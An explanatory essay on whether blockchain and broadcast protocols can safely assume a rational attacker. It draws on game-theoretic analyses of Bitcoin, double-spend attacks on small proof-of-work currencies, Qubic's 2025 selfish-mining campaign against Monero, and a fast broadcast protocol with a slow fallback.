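Miners compete to add blocks of transactions to Bitcoin's chain. To add one, a miner tries random numbers until the hash of the block falls below a target, a method called proof of work. The winner receives new coins and the block's transaction fees. Miners build on the longest chain they know, so anyone with more than half of the computing power can build a longer chain in secret, publish it and replace recent blocks. Such a reorganisation lets the attacker take back coins it has already spent.

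Badertscher and colleagues asked in 2018 why large miners don't do this to Bitcoin. They used the attack game between a designer and an attacker, and gave the attacker the expected utility

*U* = *r* · *c* · E[*B*] − *m* · E[*Q*],

where *r* is the reward for a block in coins, *c* is the price of a coin, *B* is the number of the attacker's blocks that enter the chain permanently, *m* is the cost of one attempt at the puzzle and *Q* is the number of attempts.

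If all blocks pay the same reward, the attacker's best response is to mine by the rules and publish each block immediately, or not to mine at all if mining loses money. This holds for any share of the computing power and any coin price. Each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p* whatever the attacker plans to do with the block, so hiding blocks or replacing other people's can't increase *B*. In this simple setting, the profit motive therefore removes the need to assume an honest majority. The proof keeps the puzzle's difficulty fixed, whereas real networks adjust it.

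Honest miners also need a reason to keep mining. Suppose that *n* = 100 miners each make one attempt per round, and that an attempt costs *m* = $1 and succeeds with probability *p* = 1/1000. A block then costs $1,000 on average, and if the reward is worth less than that, honest miners do best to switch off their machines. Badertscher and colleagues prove that following Bitcoin's rules is the best choice among all strategies the network would accept if the reward exceeds both *n* · *m*/*p*, which is $100,000 here, and *m*/(*p*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1)), which is about $1,104. They don't settle whether this holds for rewards between $1,000 and $100,000. Competition tends to push the cost of mining up towards the reward, so a real network probably lies in that range.

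Transaction fees make some blocks worth more than others, which can give an attacker a reason to deviate from the protocol. If only one transaction is waiting and only the attacker has received it, the attacker will keep it secret to be sure of collecting the fee. If someone else has already collected a large fee, an attacker with a majority may replace that block to take it. Badertscher and colleagues show that Bitcoin remains secure if every miner always has enough transactions to fill a block up to its maximum reward. This condition matters more as Bitcoin's supply of new coins runs out and fees become the miners' only income. The researchers suggest fixing the total reward per block and never lowering it.

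Their result shows that Bitcoin is protected in two cases. If honest miners control most of the computing power, the classical proof applies. If they don't, incentives still protect the chain, provided that high-fee transactions are plentiful and the attacker wants only mining income.

### Double-spending with rented machines

The 2018 model assumes the last condition, which is the first premise. It assumes that block contents matter to miners only through fees and that users don't collude with miners, and it leaves out attackers who might split the chain "just for the fun of it". A miner who pays an exchange and then reverses the payment violates the assumption that users and miners are separate.

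Such attacks have happened repeatedly on smaller currencies. Badertscher, Lu and Zikas list attacks on Bitcoin Cash in May 2019, Bitcoin Gold in January 2020, Ethereum Classic three times in August 2020, and Verge in February 2021, where the attacker erased 200 days of transactions. Attackers can rent the machines. One website estimated that renting a majority of Bitcoin Gold's computing power for an hour cost a few hundred dollars.

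Adding a payoff *F* for a successful reorganisation does not fix the model. The security definition lets the attacker run for any feasible length of time, so it can always earn as much by mining honestly for longer. If honest mining earns $100 an hour, for example, another 10,000 hours of it matches a $1 million double-spend. Charging the attacker for its equipment doesn't help either, for the same reason. Badertscher, Lu and Zikas call this flaw "unbounded incentives". They remove it by letting the value of block rewards fall over time until mining costs more than it earns, which limits how far ahead the attacker plans.

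With this change, a majority attack is worthwhile if

*F* > *H* − *M* + *C*,

where *H* is the most the attacker could earn by honest mining, *M* is its mining income during the attack minus running costs, and *C* is the cost of equipment. (The printed theorem subtracts *C*, which must be a slip, since expensive equipment makes an attack less attractive.) Suppose that renting a majority for long enough costs $500,000, that the attacker's blocks earn $450,000, and that honest mining with rented machines loses money. Then *H* = 0, *M* = −$50,000 and *C* = 0, so any double-spend above $50,000 pays. The block rewards refund most of the rent, because the attacker's chain becomes the official one.

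Badertscher, Lu and Zikas applied their model to Ethereum Classic with parameters from February 2021. For an attacker who planned to stay one week, renting machines was better than buying them, and a double-spend didn't cover the purchase price. For one who planned to stay 40 weeks, buying was far better. The designer therefore has to estimate how long an attacker would stay as well as how much they could gain.

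They also propose that recipients protect themselves by waiting for more blocks before treating a payment as final. If an attacker's prize and horizon are limited, it can afford a majority only for a limited time, so a long enough wait outlasts any reorganisation it could profitably produce. Their formula for this wait requires an upper limit on *F*, which is the second premise. A shop knows how much it could lose on a sale and can wait longer when the sum is large, but an attacker can cheat a hundred shops with one reorganisation, and none of them sees the total. The attack on Verge also shows how long the wait might have to be.

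### Qubic's campaign against Monero

In August 2025, a blockchain project called Qubic began a well-publicised mining campaign on Monero, a currency designed for private payments. Qubic described the campaign as a "51% takeover" and a demonstration of selfish mining, in which a miner hides new blocks so that competitors waste work on blocks that are later discarded. Qubic said it sold the Monero it mined to buy back its own token and pay bonuses to its miners.

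Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, reconstructed the campaign from node records, Qubic's own mining data and observations by Monero users. Qubic's share of all blocks averaged 23.38%. It approached or passed 50% in a few short intervals, but never reached 51% over a full day.

The campaign still disrupted the network. The Defiant reported a reorganisation of six blocks in August, and BitMEX Research, an analysis group, found no evidence of a double-spend. On 14 September, another reorganisation replaced 18 blocks. Oramas (2025), in *Monero Jumps 7% Despite 18-Block Reorg and Security Concerns*, reported 117 reversed transactions and noted that nobody had officially confirmed Qubic's role. Protos' *Qubic voids over 100 Monero transactions with longest ever 'reorg'* reported 118 and attributed the reorganisation to Qubic. Recipients usually waited for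 ten blocks, so the reorganisation was deep enough to reverse payments they considered final.

The third premise requires the attacker to play a best response, and Qubic's selfish mining does not appear to have been one. When two blocks compete and other miners almost never build on the attacker's, as was the case here, the standard formula for selfish mining breaks even at one third of the computing power. Qubic's share averaged 28.33% during the ten periods in which Lee and Kim found signs of selfish mining. At that level, the formula predicts 24.56% of the accepted blocks. Qubic got 25.75%, which was still less than its share of the computing power.

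Selfish mining can bring a delayed benefit, because discarded blocks slow the chain and the network then makes the puzzle easier. Lee and Kim estimate that this gained Qubic about 462 extra blocks between the periods. Even so, Qubic had 11,045 accepted blocks across the periods and the gaps after them, 4.0% fewer than the 11,505 it could have expected from honest mining. At eleven or more heights, Qubic's miners also wasted their own work by producing two blocks that competed with each other, which Lee and Kim suspect was a failure of coordination.

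One reply is that Qubic was maximising something else. Blockchain analyses use several utility functions, and *Slow and Steady* (Avarikioti, Karakostas et al., 2026) lists rewards and profits, each either absolute or relative to other miners, as well as penalties and outside payments. Whether an attack looks rational can depend on which function is used. In the first of Lee and Kim's ten periods, Qubic did 35.3% of the work and earned 38.0% of the accepted blocks, so it gained relative to its competitors. But the chain had slowed, and Qubic's blocks came to only 33.9% of the number the network normally produces in that time, so it earned less than it would have by mining honestly.

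Publicity is another possible aim. Monero pays a fixed 0.6 coins per block, so the shortfall of 460 blocks was worth about $65,000 to $95,000 at the prices of those months, which isn't much for worldwide attention. Zawy (2025) called the campaign a "costly advertising gimmick" in *Qubic attack on Monero*. Lee and Kim also think Qubic may have had motives beyond mining income, though they can't establish which from their data.

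A designer needs to know the attacker's utility function before an attack, which is harder than finding one that explains the attack afterwards. A designer who had assumed that miners want mining income would have wrongly predicted that a pool of Qubic's size would mine honestly.

Observers can make the same mistake in reverse. Riccardo Spagni, a former maintainer of Monero, argued that Qubic couldn't have a majority of the mining power, because with one it would have kept mining, taken all the rewards and driven other miners out. Lee and Kim's measurements support his conclusion, but his argument assumed that Qubic wanted to maximise its mining rewards.

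### Outside income, bets and sabotage

Qubic's token was a source of income outside Monero's rules, and there are many others. Block creators can often profit by choosing the order of transactions. For example, if a user is about to buy a large amount of a token, the block creator can buy some first, let the user's order push up the price, and then sell. Avarikioti and colleagues point out that the ledger's protocol can't control this income, and that enough of it could lead block creators to break the protocol.

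Their remedy is to require a slow calculation before each transaction becomes valid. If the calculation takes longer than the ledger needs to finalise a transaction, a block creator who sees the user's order can't prepare its own order in time. They also report that most past opportunities were about as large as ordinary transaction fees. This is the best argument for ignoring outside income in everyday operation, although an attacker can wait for a rare large opportunity. The proof also assumes that following the ledger's rules is an equilibrium when such opportunities don't exist.

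An attacker can also bet against the currency. A short seller borrows coins, sells them and buys them back later, profiting if the price falls. Suppose an attack loses $2 million and the attacker has sold borrowed coins worth $50 million. A 4% fall in the price covers the loss. The attacker's gain depends on how large a bet the attacker can place in the market, which the protocol's designer cannot influence.

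Such a bet is risky, however. According to Lee and Kim, Monero's price was only 1.0% lower on 17 October than on 1 August. A $50 million bet held throughout would have earned about $500,000 before borrowing costs. Oramas reports that after the 18-block reorganisation, the price was flat at first and then rose 7.4% within hours, which would have cost the same bettor about $3.7 million. One campaign is weak evidence that these bets don't pay, though, because the price might react very differently to the theft of a large sum.

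Zawy points out more generally that if mining machines have no other profitable use, their owners lose money when an attack drives the currency's price down. Monero's puzzle is meant for ordinary processors, whose owners can switch to other work. Bitcoin's specialised machines give their owners a reason to protect the price, but this doesn't restrain someone who only rents the machines, or an owner who has bet more on a fall in the price than the machines are worth.

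Some attackers want to destroy the system and don't need a profit. Lee and Kim use the term "Goldfinger attack", from work by Kroll, Davey and Felten in 2013, for an attack whose benefit comes from weakening the target currency. The attacker might be a competing currency or a hostile government. An expected loss doesn't deter such attackers, but its size still matters because their budgets are limited. A designer worried about sabotage should therefore estimate how much an hour of disruption costs the attacker in total. In Lee and Kim's data, selfish mining cost Qubic only 4% of its expected mining income, so Qubic could have continued for a long time.

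### When detection is welcome

Protocols for timid attackers, and those that rely on a deterrence factor, need the fifth premise to hold. Qubic, a clear counterexample, announced its campaign in advance and presented the disruption as an achievement. Monero blocks don't show who mined them, but each week Qubic published keys that let anyone identify its blocks from the week before. A protocol that raises an alarm when it detects tampering would have helped Qubic's publicity.

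Qubic tried to avoid detection during an attack, when exposure could spoil it, but lost nothing if it was exposed afterwards. Monero users monitored its network, reconstructed hidden blocks and tried to publish them early. Qubic responded by encrypting messages, changing keys and withholding transactions from its own miners until it released a block. A designer who assumes that attackers fear detection needs to specify when detection happens and what the attacker then loses.

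The assumption that an attacker is rational is much safer if the attacker has something to lose. A hospital that cheats in a joint computation can lose its licence, and a network operator can lose a contract, but someone who rents machines for an afternoon under a false name risks neither.

### A fast broadcast with a slow fallback

A designer who is unsure about the attacker's motives can build a protocol that saves time when the attacker is timid and remains secure when the attacker is not. Yamashita and Yasunaga's broadcast protocol does this. It relies on the fact that, if at most *t* parties are corrupted, any *t* + 1 signatures from different parties include at least one from an honest party.

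1. The sender signs its message and sends it to everyone.
2. Each party signs the message it received and passes it on to everyone.
3. A party that receives *t* + 1 of these countersignatures, and none for a different message, signs the whole set and sends it to everyone. The set proves that at least one honest party passed the message on to all the others.
4. A party that receives *t* + 1 such sets, and none for a different message, combines them into a "proof of agreement", signs it and sends it to everyone.
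5. A party that receives *t* + 1 signed proofs of agreement outputs the message and stops.

If nobody interferes, everyone finishes in round 5. A party that can't finish continues with Dolev and Strong's protocol to spread any proof of agreement, and stops by round *t* + 5. If it has accepted a proof by then, it outputs the message. Otherwise it outputs a failure symbol and accuses the sender of cheating.

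No attacker can make two honest parties output different messages. Proofs of agreement for two messages could exist only if honest parties had passed on both in round 2. Everyone would then have seen the conflict, so no honest party would have signed a set in round 3. The slow phase ensures that if one honest party outputs the message, all do. This works only if parties follow Dolev and Strong's original rule and accept a proof with *k* signatures in the *k*th round of that phase. The formal description instead requires *t* + 1 signatures at the end, and the honest parties may never produce that many.

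With 100 parties and *t* = 49, Dolev and Strong's protocol takes 50 rounds. Yamashita and Yasunaga's takes five rounds if the attacker is harmless and at most 54 if it isn't, so a wrong guess about the attacker adds at most four rounds. The messages are also larger. Total communication in the fast case grows with *n*³, or with *n*² if the parties use a scheme that compresses many signatures into one.

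The fallback protects less when half or more of the parties may be corrupted. With *t* = 50, each step needs 51 signatures and there may be only 50 honest parties. If the corrupted parties stay silent, all honest parties output the failure symbol and accuse an honest sender. The honest parties still agree, but classical security also requires them to receive the sender's message. With *t* = 99, a single crashed machine has the same effect. Yamashita and Yasunaga acknowledge the false accusation and note that it doesn't contradict their definition. Their utility function doesn't count a failure symbol as a success, and nobody accuses the corrupted parties, so the attacker gets the same utility from silence as from harmless behaviour.

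The saving in time depends on a similar tie in the attacker's utility. A corrupted sender and its accomplices can hold back a proof of agreement until nearly the end, then give it to one honest party. Everyone outputs the same message in round *t* + 5, and nobody raises an alarm. The utility function leaves out delay, so the attacker has no reason to avoid causing it. An attacker who gains even slightly from delay will slow down every broadcast it can.

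Some fallbacks are much cheaper, such as the longer hashes that protect Fujita and colleagues' public-channel protocol against malicious attackers.

### Choosing a model for a deployment

Whether a rational attacker can be assumed depends first on whether the participants have identities or deposits they can lose. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, describe the opposite case, in which unknown players may use many identifiers and start or stop at any time. Covert security and protocols for timid attackers are poor choices there unless the players first pay a deposit. Assuming an honest majority is also unsafe if anyone can rent a majority. A small proof-of-work currency can have both problems, and its users are then better off waiting longer for payments than relying on either assumption.

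It is safer to assume a rational attacker when the harm from an attack can be reversed. For example, if an exchange can hold a suspicious withdrawal for a day, a mistake about the attacker's motives may cause only a delay. Nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again, so a protocol that handles such records should keep them private whatever the attacker does, even if it relies on incentives for on-time delivery.

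Guarantees that assume a rational attacker are also more reliable when the designer can limit the attacker's gain. A ledger can cap the payments it finalises quickly, and a committee can change its key every round so that one leak reveals little. The limit is much harder to enforce if people can build new financial products on the system or bet on its failure, because the potential gain can then grow after the designer has set the deposit or the waiting period.

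Finally, classical security may require little extra work. If at most four parties in a broadcast can be corrupted, Dolev and Strong's protocol takes no more than five rounds, so assuming a timid attacker saves no time. But when two companies want to exchange secrets, no protocol can guarantee fairness if one of them may be malicious. They can still use classical methods to keep their inputs private and the results correct, and rely on each other's incentives only for fairness.
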